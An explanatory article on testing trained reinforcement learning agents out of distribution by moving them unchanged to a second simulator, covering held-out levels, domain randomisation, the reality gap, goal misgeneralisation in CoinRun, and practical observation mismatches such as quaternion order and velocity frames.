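# Testing agents out of distribution by moving them to a different simulator

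## Simulators, levels and what an agent meets on deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and a new observation of its surroundings, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards actions that earn more reward. This can take millions of attempts, most of the early ones bad, so researchers usually train the agent in a simulator, a program that stands in for a road, a robot's workbench or a video game. Eventually the agent has to work outside that simulator. To estimate how well it will do there, researchers commonly test it on unfamiliar levels, which are new maps or settings from the same simulator. A stricter test moves the trained agent, unchanged, into a different simulator that other people built on a separate codebase.

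### Markov decision processes

The usual description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, dynamics $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The state is everything that determines what happens next. The dynamics give the next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters. The discount sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

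CartPole, a control problem from 1983, is simple enough to describe in full. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The agent can push the cart left or right. The dynamics are the equations of motion, which use the current state and the push to calculate the state a fiftieth of a second later. The reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is still up. An episode, which is one attempt from a fresh start, ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps.

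A policy is the rule that turns what the agent receives into an action. "Push towards the side the pole is leaning" is a policy, if a crude one. In current work the rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights in search of the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With a discount of 0.99, balancing the pole for all 200 steps is worth about 86.6, and dropping it after 20 is worth about 18.2. The choice of discount matters more when the reward comes late. In CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI built for testing agents, the only reward is a coin at the far end of the level, perhaps 500 steps away. At a discount of 0.99 that coin would be worth under 1% of its face value at the start of the level. At the 0.999 that the designers chose, it is worth about 61%.

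In CartPole, the agent observes the full state. In many other tasks, it gets only an observation, such as a camera image. A partially observable MDP models these tasks by adding a set of observations and a function from states to observations. A single image of a running character, for instance, does not show its speed. CoinRun includes velocity in the image by painting two small squares in the corner, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical.

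### The five pieces of a simulator

An MDP is a formal description, and a simulator is the program that implements it. For testing, it helps to split that program into five parts, all of which CoinRun has.

| Piece | What it does | In CoinRun | What a new level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level generator | Builds a level from a seed (a number that fixes all the random choices) | Picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number and size of sections and the frequency of obstacles | The layout that comes out, but not the generator |
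| Dynamics | Computes the next state | Moves the character and kills it if it touches an obstacle | Nothing |
| Observation function | Turns the state into what the agent receives | Draws a 64 × 64 colour image centred on the character | What is in the picture, but not how the program draws it |
| Action interface | Accepts the agent's commands | Takes one command per step from a fixed list | Nothing |
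| Scorer | Gives reward and ends the episode | Pays a fixed amount for the coin; stops at the coin, at death or after 1,000 steps | Nothing |

A new CoinRun level is a new arrangement of familiar parts. The character moves exactly as it did in training, and the two squares are still in the corner of the picture.

In some simulators, a level can also change the physical parameters. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built a version of CartPole in which the strength of the push and the length and mass of the pole can vary between episodes. A heavier pole changes the dynamics in the sense that the same push has a different effect, but the equations keep the same form and only the value for the mass changes.

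Variation in dynamics is also less common. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 55 environments that can test generalisation in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The starting state varies in 42 of them, the observations in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. They explain that rearranging or recolouring objects is easier than writing a physics engine with adjustable parameters. They included no environment for changing the action interface, because their definition of the problem keeps the set of actions fixed.

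### Contexts, and three ways to choose a test

That definition is the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context $c$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. The context determines the level and can be a seed, a map or a list of parameter settings. The full state is a pair $(s', c)$, where $s'$ is the ordinary state and $c$ stays constant for the whole episode. The starting state, dynamics, observations and reward may all depend on $c$. A distribution $p(c)$ gives the probability of each level.

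Testing then requires two sets of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average return on the first and on the second. The gap can mislead by itself, since an agent that acts at random will do equally badly on both sets and have a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reading it alongside the test score.

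A test's difficulty depends on where its contexts lie relative to the training contexts. In CartPole, for example, an agent might train on episodes where half vary the pole's length between 0.25 and 0.75 with its mass fixed at 0.1, and the other half vary the mass between 0.05 and 0.5 with the length fixed at 0.5. A test with length 0.6 and mass 0.1 comes from the same distribution as training, which is called interpolation. A test with length 0.7 and mass 0.4 combines values that the agent has seen only separately, which is called combinatorial interpolation. A test with length 1.0 lies outside the training range, which is called extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly, because training doesn't determine how the policy should handle values it has never seen.

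Packer and colleagues measured the drop on CartPole and five other control tasks. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) and counted the share of episodes in which the agent reached a set goal. Agents that trained and tested on one fixed setting succeeded 78% of the time. The success rate was 71% when agents trained and tested on the same range of random settings, and 48% on a combined score for tests that did not match the training settings. Results varied widely by task and algorithm. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to travel 20 metres, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%, whereas another standard algorithm, A2C, lost almost nothing on CartPole. The size of the drop also depends partly on the ranges, which the experimenters picked by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed setting would struggle on the wider range and fail on the extreme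 one, so the ordering of the scores is probably more informative than the exact numbers.

An experimenter who can set only the seed cannot make any of these distinctions. Seed 7 does not lie between seeds 6 and 8 in any useful sense, so the experimenter can choose only how many seeds to train on. Kirk and colleagues argue for simulators that combine random generation with controls over individual factors. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) also criticizes seed-based benchmarks and uses CARL, a benchmark whose users can set the features of each environment directly.

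### Held-out levels: CoinRun, Procgen and after

Even seed-based testing, which trains an agent on one set of levels and scores it on another, was an advance. For years researchers routinely scored agents on the same environments used for training, a practice that *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, likens to testing on the training set in supervised learning.

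Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs before it does as well on new levels as on those it trained on. They trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on an effectively unlimited supply. The agent trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the scores were 90% and 78%, and even with 16,000 a small gap remained (89% against 88%). The agents trained on few levels had largely memorised them. A larger network narrowed the gap with far fewer levels, and after training on 4,000 it solved 96% of new ones.

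One game is limited evidence, and a year later much the same team released Procgen, a suite of 16 small games that includes CoinRun. The generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). All 16 games use the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64 × 64 image. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, and testing on the full distribution of levels. In almost every game the agents overfitted to small training sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

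Cobbe and colleagues also showed how misleading a training score can be. They gave agents the levels in a fixed order, so that finishing one led to the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The 200-level protocol is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 of each game and tests on all levels from 200 up. Other work has extended the idea. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports on a 2020 Procgen competition whose organisers wrote four extra games and held them back to judge the entries. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists procedurally generated grid worlds, physics environments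 and three-dimensional worlds among the successors. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains the agent inside a world model, a neural network that has learned to imitate the game from recorded play on 200 levels, and then tests it on unseen levels of the real game. The dynamics in training therefore only approximate those in the test.

A held-out score also needs a baseline and a stated rule for choosing actions before anyone can interpret it. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a policy that picks actions at random on the same levels. In the game Heist, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on their training levels, against 3.54 for random play, but the longer training did not improve their score on new levels, which had been no better than random play in the shorter runs. In Miner, the score depended on how actions were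 chosen from the probabilities that the policy network assigns them. Sampling from those probabilities gave 5.93 on held-out levels, about five times the random-play score of 1.17, while always taking the most likely action gave 0.60 with the same network on the same levels, which is worse than random play. Most games were trained for only 8 million steps, where the Procgen designers recommend 25 million at the easy setting, and the two rules would differ less for a policy that strongly favours one action.

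### Zero-shot transfer and the reality gap

The agent's weights stay frozen in all the CoinRun and Procgen tests. Running a trained policy in a new environment with no further training there is called zero-shot transfer. An earlier benchmark based on the game *Sonic the Hedgehog* instead allowed a million steps of practice on the test levels. Under zero-shot transfer, a policy with a memory can still adapt to what it observes within an episode. Kirk and colleagues defend the restriction on practical grounds. Learning during deployment can be slow and dangerous, an agent that will keep learning still has to perform acceptably when first deployed, and where safety calls for an expensive audit of the policy, every update would require another audit.

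Roboticists have the most experience with this, because a robot's policy is often trained in simulation and then run on a physical machine. The most popular way to prepare a policy for that move is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated it early on with a network that locates objects on a table (a component of a robot's vision, not a full agent). They randomised textures, lights, camera position and clutter without trying to make the scenes realistic, hoping that the real world would look like one more variation. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, so it transferred but lost some accuracy.

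Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the simulator's dynamics. Their policy learned in simulation to push an object to a target, then did the task about as well on a real robot arm without any training on the arm. Domain randomisation widens the training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ in the hope that reality falls inside or near them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual first step as calibrating the simulator against the physical system, so that random variation around that calibration covers the real system. But learning gets harder and slower as the variation grows.

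What the randomisation has to cover is the reality gap, the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate it from the performance gap, which is the difference in a given policy's return between the two,

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|.$$

A robust policy can have a small performance gap across a large reality gap. But even a small reality gap can produce a large performance gap if the policy scores very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the physics that exist nowhere else.

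Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to nearly every piece of a simulator. The dynamics treat robot parts as perfectly rigid and reduce contact between surfaces to a few points. Simulated cameras leave out lens flare, and simulated depth sensors leave out much of the noise. The scorer may rely on exact collision data that no real sensor provides. The action interface, which the contextual definition holds fixed, also changes. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded force instantly, while real ones lag, and the manufacturer's control software may filter or cap a command before the motor receives it. A held-out level from the training simulator contains none of these changes, which is the main reason to look for a test that contains at least some of them, such as a second simulator.

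## Why changing the simulator tests something that new levels do not

The idea of testing an agent in a second simulator came up in a short exchange on the online forum LessWrong. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner (2021), in *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization*, had suggested measuring how much more computing power agents need to generalise as their tasks get more complex. They had in mind XLand, DeepMind's simulator of procedurally generated maps and tasks, though they thought it was still far from any real-world environment. They wanted to consider new tasks both inside and outside the training distribution, but cautioned that good performance outside it might be impossible even in simple environments, depending on what "outside" means.

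A commenter suggested using a different simulator for the out-of-distribution tasks, expecting this to better represent the shift to real-world deployment. The person who replied, apparently one of the post's authors, agreed that this could be useful where feasible. It would require another simulator with "compatible state- and action-spaces and somewhat similar dynamics".

Those conditions rule out many simulators, even some with similar tasks. Another commenter on the same post later announced XLand-MiniGrid, a very fast reimplementation of XLand as a grid world. Different people wrote its code, and its tasks are similar, but an agent trained in the three-dimensional original could not run in it unmodified, because the observations and actions are of a different kind.

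### The argument in four steps

The commenter gave no reason for expecting a second simulator to come closer to deployment. The argument is probably something like this:

1. Deployment changes some features that all levels of the training simulator share, such as how it computes contact or how quickly a motor responds.
2. Held-out levels keep those features fixed.
3. A second simulator changes them.
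4. So, of the two tests, only the second simulator can expose an agent that relies on them.

The limits of held-out levels are easy to state exactly. Write $f$ for the shared features, $f_0$ for their value in the training simulator, and $J(\pi; c, f)$ for a policy's expected return on the level with context $c$. Suppose that two policies satisfy

$$J(\pi_1; c, f_0) = J(\pi_2; c, f_0) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

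Any set of levels, however large, then gives the two policies the same expected score. At some other value $f_1$, one policy might work perfectly and the other fail every time. Adding held-out levels reduces the random error in the score but provides no information about how either policy performs at $f_1$.

This would matter less if training tended to pick the policy that works at both values. There is some reason to expect the opposite. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "simulation optimization bias": when the simulator is even slightly wrong, the training algorithm can exploit its errors, and the resulting behaviour may damage a real robot. A simple way to see why is to write

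$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that particular policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest sum. A policy can get there by being good at the task or by having a large $e$. Even if the errors average out to zero across all policies, they probably won't for the winner, because a large positive error is one of the things that makes a policy win.

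### An agent that runs through walls

In a hypothetical simulator, an agent steers a small ball across a large hall to a target. A 10 cm thick wall with a doorway at one end separates the ball from the target. The level generator varies the shape of the hall and the positions of the wall, doorway, ball and target. The simulator computes motion in steps of 0.02 seconds and checks for collisions only at the end of each step. If the ball is inside the wall at that moment, it stops immediately.

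The ball's top speed is 8 metres per second, so it can cover 16 cm in one step, more than the wall's thickness. If a step ends less than 6 cm in front of the wall, the next one ends on the far side and the simulator never registers a collision, which programmers call tunnelling. A ball that arrives at full speed after a random run-up gets through 37.5% of the time (6 cm out of every 16), so the agent is likely to discover this by chance during training. The agent also observes its distance from the wall, so it can learn to time the run-up and get through on every attempt.

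Suppose going through the wall takes 100 steps and going round by the doorway takes 300. With a reward of 1 at the target and a discount of 0.99, the discounted return is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ for the shortcut and $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$ for the doorway, so training favours the shortcut by a factor of more than seven. The shortcut also works on all the held-out levels, since each has a 10 cm wall and a 0.02-second time step.

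A second simulator accepts commands at the same rate but computes motion in steps of 0.005 seconds. The ball covers at most 4 cm per step, so some step has to end inside the wall, whatever the run-up. In this simulator, the agent's success rate falls from 100% to zero, although the maps, observations and commands are unchanged.

The table compares this agent with one that learned to use the doorway, and adds three more tests.

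| Test | Agent that goes through the wall | Agent that uses the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out levels from the training simulator | 100% | 100% |
| Training simulator, with walls 20 cm thick | 0% | 100% |
| Second simulator with 0.005-second steps | 0% | 100% |
| Second simulator with 0.02-second steps and the same collision check | 100% | 100% |
| Second simulator with 0.005-second steps and a very slippery floor | 0% | Low, because the ball slides past the doorway |

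Something similar has happened with simulated robots. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers trained neural networks to imitate the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and then trained walking policies inside those networks. The networks were accurate on held-out recordings. Inside the simpler, single-network versions, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but in a physics simulator the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls for the networks to learn from, and training led the policies into situations the recordings did not cover. Inside the networks, the policies' states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data than those of a reference policy.

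A learned simulator is probably much easier to exploit than a hand-written physics engine, so a drop this large may not be typical. But as with the wall, the held-out check came from the same source as the training data and did not reveal the problem.

### Does deployment change what the levels share?

For a robot the answer is clearly yes, because the differences between simulation and reality affect contact, sensors and motors on every level. For other agents it depends on what the simulator is for. In the hall with the wall, tunnelling is a fault if the simulator stands in for a real room. If researchers only want the highest possible score, tunnelling is a good solution and there is no fault to expose.

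Sometimes an agent is deployed in another program, such as a video game. *On the Verge of Solving Rocket League using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports on agents trained in a copy of Rocket League, a football game played with cars, and then moved to the real game. The researchers built the copy in the Unity game engine and adapted its physics to match the original. A striker trained with all these adaptations scored in about 75% of episodes after the move, but its performance collapsed when the researchers switched off single adaptations. A goalkeeper saved nearly every ball whichever adaptations were on, because it only has to hit the ball somehow.

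So a change in the shared features matters only if the task is sensitive to it. An earlier paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020), supports this. It treats different engines as "simulated realities" and compares several training algorithms across them on common control tasks. Agents generalised well in some environments, and how well they did depended on the environment and the task rather than on the algorithm. An evaluator who sees only the goalkeeper's result might conclude that the physics had transferred, when the task was just too easy to reveal the differences.

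### Does a second simulator change the right things?

This premise is the weakest of the four, because nobody designs the second simulator to differ from the first in the ways that reality does. The test works as intended for features that both deployment and the second simulator change. If an agent relies on a feature that only deployment changes, it passes the test and then fails in use. An agent that relies on a feature that only the second simulator changes fails the test, even though that feature would have stayed the same in deployment.

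Two simulators may well share a simplification that reality lacks. In the table, the wall-running agent scores 100% in a second simulator with the same step length and collision check. Separate simulators can also run on the same physics engine and inherit its quirks. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) traces one such quirk to a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, a widely used engine. The threshold produces false contacts, which make the simulator throw an object out after a robot has put it in the right place. Such failures were frequent in the paper's tests of more than ten robot-control models. Moving an agent between two simulators that both use PhysX with this threshold would leave the quirk in place, however different the rest of the code.

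The opposite problem is that too much changes at once. On the slippery floor, even the agent that uses the doorway does badly, so a low score there is not evidence of tunnelling. Real simulators also differ in several ways at once. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, points out that tuning one simulator to match a robot may not carry over to another, because the two implement physics differently. If a team copies its tuned friction values to a second simulator, that simulator could therefore match the robot less closely than the first. Redoing the tuning takes so much work that teams tend to stay with one simulator.

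A change can also be so large that it amounts to a new task. In the student report *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?*, Liu and Sjoqvist fine-tuned a language-model agent on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. The agent coped with changes to its prompt but did not transfer to environments with different objects and sub-goals. This failure shows a limit of the agent, but it is weak evidence that the agent relied on a simulator's quirks, because it had never learned those tasks. The LessWrong reply's condition of "somewhat similar dynamics" helps exclude such cases, but it does not specify how similar the dynamics must be.

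### Could domain randomisation do the same job?

If training already varies friction, mass and delay, a second simulator that changes only those features adds little. Muratore and colleagues trained policies this way, using an estimate of the optimisation bias to decide when to stop. The policies worked on two real systems without further training.

But randomisation helps only with the properties it varies. In the hall, an agent could train across a wide range of masses and floor surfaces and still learn to run through the wall, as long as the ball could reach a high enough speed. Varying the wall's thickness up to 20 cm or the length of the time step would discourage this, but someone has to think of varying them, and the simulator has to allow it.

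*PolySim* (2025) addresses this by varying the simulator itself. It trains a controller for a humanoid robot in several simulators at once, so that the controller cannot depend on the assumptions of any one of them. This reduced tracking errors when the controller was moved between simulators, and the controller also ran on a real Unitree G1 robot without further tuning. The paper also proves a tighter upper bound on the bias than for training in one simulator. A tighter bound does not guarantee a smaller bias, but the experimental results are consistent with one.

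A simulator used in training is no longer unfamiliar to the agent, so the evaluator needs another one for testing. The extra test is still worth running because a policy trained with randomised parameters can pass in one new engine and fail in another.

### The coin that moved

A second simulator can expose such an agent when ordinary held-out levels cannot, but levels that an experimenter has deliberately edited can expose it too. CoinRun is the best-known example of this kind of editing.

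The coin in the standard game is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places they could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

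More training levels of the usual kind do not solve the problem. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels, over six times the largest fixed set in the original CoinRun experiments. When the coin was moved, this agent got it on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Agents can score this high because the coin is often on their way.

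The agent mostly heads right, but it is less clear whether it ignores the coin completely. The 2021 researchers calculated how often their agents would have missed an invisible coin, and found that the agents missed the visible one less often than that, even when training had always put it at the end. This suggests that the coin attracts the agents somewhat. The 2023 paper suggests that its own gap of 3.63 percentage points may instead arise because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava and so covers more of the level.

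Breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level does help. The 2021 researchers found less misgeneralisation as they randomised the coin's position in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within just the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to generalise to coins anywhere.

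Suppose another team had rewritten CoinRun from scratch, with a new physics engine and new artwork, but had left the coin in its usual place, the one regularity that mattered. An agent that could handle the new physics would still have run to the right, touched the coin and received full marks.

This is likely to be a general problem with the method. The coin's position is part of the task's design, and a team that builds a compatible version will usually copy that design. The more closely the second simulator matches the first, the easier it is to run the agent there, but the more of these regularities it keeps.

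Editing the levels has the opposite strengths. The cause of the failure was clear because only the coin moved, but the researchers first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered. In the hall, thickening the wall to 20 cm would expose the tunnelling agent with as little effort, but an experimenter who had not noticed the tunnelling would have little reason to try it. A second simulator with a shorter time step exposes the tunnelling even if nobody suspected it.

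Held-out levels are still the right test for memorisation, and an agent that fails them hardly needs a harder test. Edited levels can confirm or rule out a particular suspicion, if the simulator allows the edit. A second simulator can reveal a dependence that nobody thought to look for. However, a pass is evidence only about the features that changed, and a failure may come from a flaw in the new simulator, such as the false contacts in PhysX. An evaluator can also combine the last two tests by moving the coin in the second simulator, ideally after checking that the agent can still play there with the coin in its usual place. Otherwise, a missed coin could just mean that the agent cannot handle the new physics.

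## Matching what the agent observes

The LessWrong reply called for "compatible state- and action-spaces". For observations, this has to mean that the two simulators' lists have the same length and the same quantity in each position. A policy network receives only a list of numbers, and in training its weights adapt to what each position stands for. If the seventh number is the right knee's angle in the training simulator but the left hip's angle in the second one, the network still produces an action, but the action is wrong.

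No error message appears when this happens. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for training humanoid robots, calls such mistakes "silent bugs". 5usu, a developer who moved a custom robot from one physics engine to another, warns that the result looks like poor transfer even when the policy is fine.

### Four kinds of mismatch

| Mismatch | Example | What the evaluator can do |
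|---|---|---|
| A variable has a different name, position or unit | Joint angles in degrees instead of radians | Reorder or rescale it |
| The second simulator lacks a variable but supplies others that determine it | A full orientation instead of tilt angles | Compute it |
| A variable is missing, and nothing available determines it | No contact sensors in the feet | Add it to the second simulator, or retrain the agent without it |
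| A variable has the same name but another meaning | Angular velocity measured along the robot's axes or the world's | Discover the difference, then convert |

The code that makes these conversions is a translator. Here it is a set of fixed formulas, but it can also be a trained network. Extra variables in the second simulator are not a problem, because the translator can drop them.

### Order, units and scale

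Physics engines can list the same robot's joints in different orders. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* gives an example with five joints. Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, follows each limb to its end before starting the next, so it lists joints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Isaac Sim works outwards through all limbs at once and lists 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Three of the five positions agree, which makes the mismatch easy to miss.

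Two simulators can list a robot's joints in different orders, so moving a policy between them requires a file that lists the joint names in both orders. *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide to NVIDIA's robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, uses such a file to move policies between PhysX and Newton, a newer open-source engine. A script puts the second simulator's readings into the training order, runs the policy, and puts its commands back into the second simulator's order. Isaac Lab's developers tested this on four robots in both directions. The script requires body readings to come before joint readings, so any other layout needs new code.

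Mismatched units are equally simple to fix once someone notices them. A policy trained on radians that receives degrees gets values about 57 times too large. Zero points can differ too. Isaac Lab commonly gives joint angles relative to a default pose, and in that pose some joints of the four-legged ANYmal D are at 0.4 or −0.8 radians, so a reading of 0 can mean a bent knee.

Training code often normalises each entry as well, replacing $x$ with $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the entry's mean and standard deviation in training. The evaluator has to use the same statistics in the second simulator. Suppose a robot's torso height averaged 0.50 m in training with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The network then receives a height of 0.60 m as +2. If the evaluator recalculates the statistics in a second simulator where the average is 0.60 m, the network receives the same height as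 0, which in training meant 0.50 m. Recalculating also adapts the system to the test, which zero-shot transfer is supposed to rule out.

### A robot that appears to be upside down

Many simulators describe orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$ about an axis $(u_x, u_y, u_z)$ of length 1, they are

$$w = \cos\frac{\theta}{2}, \qquad (x, y, z) = \sin\frac{\theta}{2}\,(u_x, u_y, u_z).$$

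The number $w$ is the scalar part of the quaternion. An upright robot facing forwards has no rotation, so $w = 1$ and the other three numbers are zero. Some engines put the scalar first and return $(1,0,0,0)$ for this pose, while others put it last and return $(0,0,0,1)$.

Suppose a policy trained on quaternions with the scalar last moves to a simulator that puts it first. When the robot stands upright, the simulator returns $(1,0,0,0)$. In the policy's convention, this means $x = 1$ and $w = 0$. Since $w = \cos(\theta/2)$, this is a 180-degree rotation about the $x$ axis, which points forwards, so the input describes a robot on its back. The vertical component of the robot's "up" direction, $1 - 2(x^2 + y^2)$, is −1 for this input, compared with 1 for an upright robot.

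If the robot leans 10 degrees to one side, the simulator returns about $(0.996, 0.087, 0, 0)$. Read with the scalar last, this describes a robot that is still exactly upside down but has its heading turned by 10 degrees. The policy therefore receives a change of heading instead of the lean it needs to correct.

The opposite move has a milder effect. For a policy trained on scalar-first quaternions, $(0,0,0,1)$ represents a half turn about the vertical axis, so the robot appears to be upright but facing backwards. The robot might balance well but walk the wrong way.

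The conventions below, for current and recent software, come from four sources. Newton's *Conventions* covers Newton and MuJoCo, a physics engine common in reinforcement learning research. Isaac Lab's guide to its version 3.0 covers Isaac Lab and PhysX, the NVIDIA tutorial covers Isaac Gym, and the user notes *PyBullet Ant Environment* cover PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet engine.

| Software | Order | Upright robot |
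|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Scalar first | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| PyBullet | Scalar last | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| PhysX | Scalar last | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Newton | Scalar last | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Isaac Gym preview releases | Scalar last | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Isaac Lab 2.x | Scalar first | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Isaac Lab 3.0 | Scalar last | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Isaac Lab changed its quaternion order between versions to match PhysX and Newton, so an evaluator needs to know which version is in use. Newton's page lists Isaac Lab as scalar first, which is out of date for version 3.0. Isaac Lab's developers provide a tool that searches code for possible quaternions by looking for four numbers whose squares add up to about 1, but they advise checking the results by hand because some may be colours.

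### Same name, another meaning

MuJoCo gives a free-moving body's angular velocity along the body's own axes, while Isaac Lab gives it along the world's axes. Suppose a robot has turned 90 degrees to its left and is tipping forwards at 1 radian per second. Its angular velocity is $(0, 1, 0)$ along its own axes and $(-1, 0, 0)$ along the world's axes. A policy trained on the robot's axes would respond to the second vector as if the robot were tipping to the left. The two vectors are identical when the robot is upright and facing along the world's $x$ axis, so a quick look at the start of an episode would not reveal the problem.

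Linear velocity has a smaller version of the same trouble. Newton's developers note that MuJoCo measures it at the origin of the body's coordinate frame, whereas PhysX measures it at the centre of mass. If those points are 10 cm apart and the body turns at 2 radians per second, the readings can differ by 0.2 metres per second. Both differences have exact conversions. If $R$ is the matrix that rotates the body's axes into the world's, and $r$ is the offset from the body's origin to its centre of mass in world axes, then

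$$\omega_{\text{world}} = R\,\omega_{\text{body}}, \qquad v_{\text{centre}} = v_{\text{origin}} + \omega_{\text{world}} \times r.$$

A name can also change meaning between versions of one product. In Isaac Lab 2.x, the `Imu` sensor supplied position, velocity and acceleration, and users set by hand how gravity entered the acceleration. In version 3.0, the developers renamed that sensor `Pva` and gave the name `Imu` to a new sensor, which measures only angular velocity and linear acceleration and always includes gravity in the acceleration. On a motionless robot, the new `Imu` shows an acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared and `Pva` shows zero.

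### History, noise and cameras

Some policies receive the last few observations stacked together. The number of observations, their order and the time between them have to match, and so does whatever fills the stack at the start of an episode. Five readings span 0.08 seconds at 50 per second but 0.04 seconds at 100 per second, so a policy trained at the slower rate that infers speed from the differences between readings would estimate half the true speed at the faster one.

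The evaluator has to decide how to handle sensor noise in the second simulator. NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim* shows a configuration that adds random noise of up to ±0.1 to the body's measured velocity. Copying that noise helps isolate the effect of the physics. Leaving it out usually makes the task easier, and using a different noise model adds another change to the test. Any of these choices can be reasonable, as long as the evaluator reports it.

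The main camera settings are resolution, field of view and mounting. ManiSkill's source code for a simulated four-legged robot sets a video camera to 512 × 512 pixels with a 60-degree field of view. An object 10 cm wide and 1 m in front of the camera covers about 44 pixels. With a 90-degree field of view it covers about 26, so a policy that learned to judge distance by size at 60 degrees would place the object about 1.7 m away.

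A translator can crop the centre of the 90-degree image and enlarge it to imitate the 60-degree one, with some loss of detail. It can't turn the 60-degree image into the 90-degree one, because the narrow image leaves out the edges of the scene. Similarly, a camera mounted elsewhere may not capture surfaces that the original camera did, so it is better to move the camera in the second simulator. The position of a laser scanner has to match too. RoboVerse's *Humanoid Locomotion* has one setting for the robot part that carries the scanner and another for the height of the scanner's optical centre above its mounting point.

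### When a variable is missing

Suppose an agent learned to stop at red lights and go at green ones, and the second simulator shows where the lights are but not their colour. If each colour is equally likely, no policy can choose correctly more than half the time. We couldn't tell from a score of 50% whether the agent can handle the new physics.

The evaluator could replace a missing variable with a constant, such as "green" or the variable's average in training. But the policy then receives combinations of inputs it may never have seen, such as a green light with cars crossing in front of it. If the agent fails, the constant may be the cause. One control is to feed the agent the same constant in the training simulator. A large drop in performance there shows that the missing variable alone can cause failure, without any change in physics.

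Sometimes the agent can do without the missing variable. For example, a policy with memory might estimate speed from successive positions. The evaluator can also retrain the agent without the variable and test that version in the second simulator, which is a fair test, but of a different agent. The cleanest option is to add the variable to the second simulator's observations, since its state usually contains the information. If the simulator does not model the quantity and the policy depends on it, there may be no fair way to test that agent there.

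### One robot, two observation vectors

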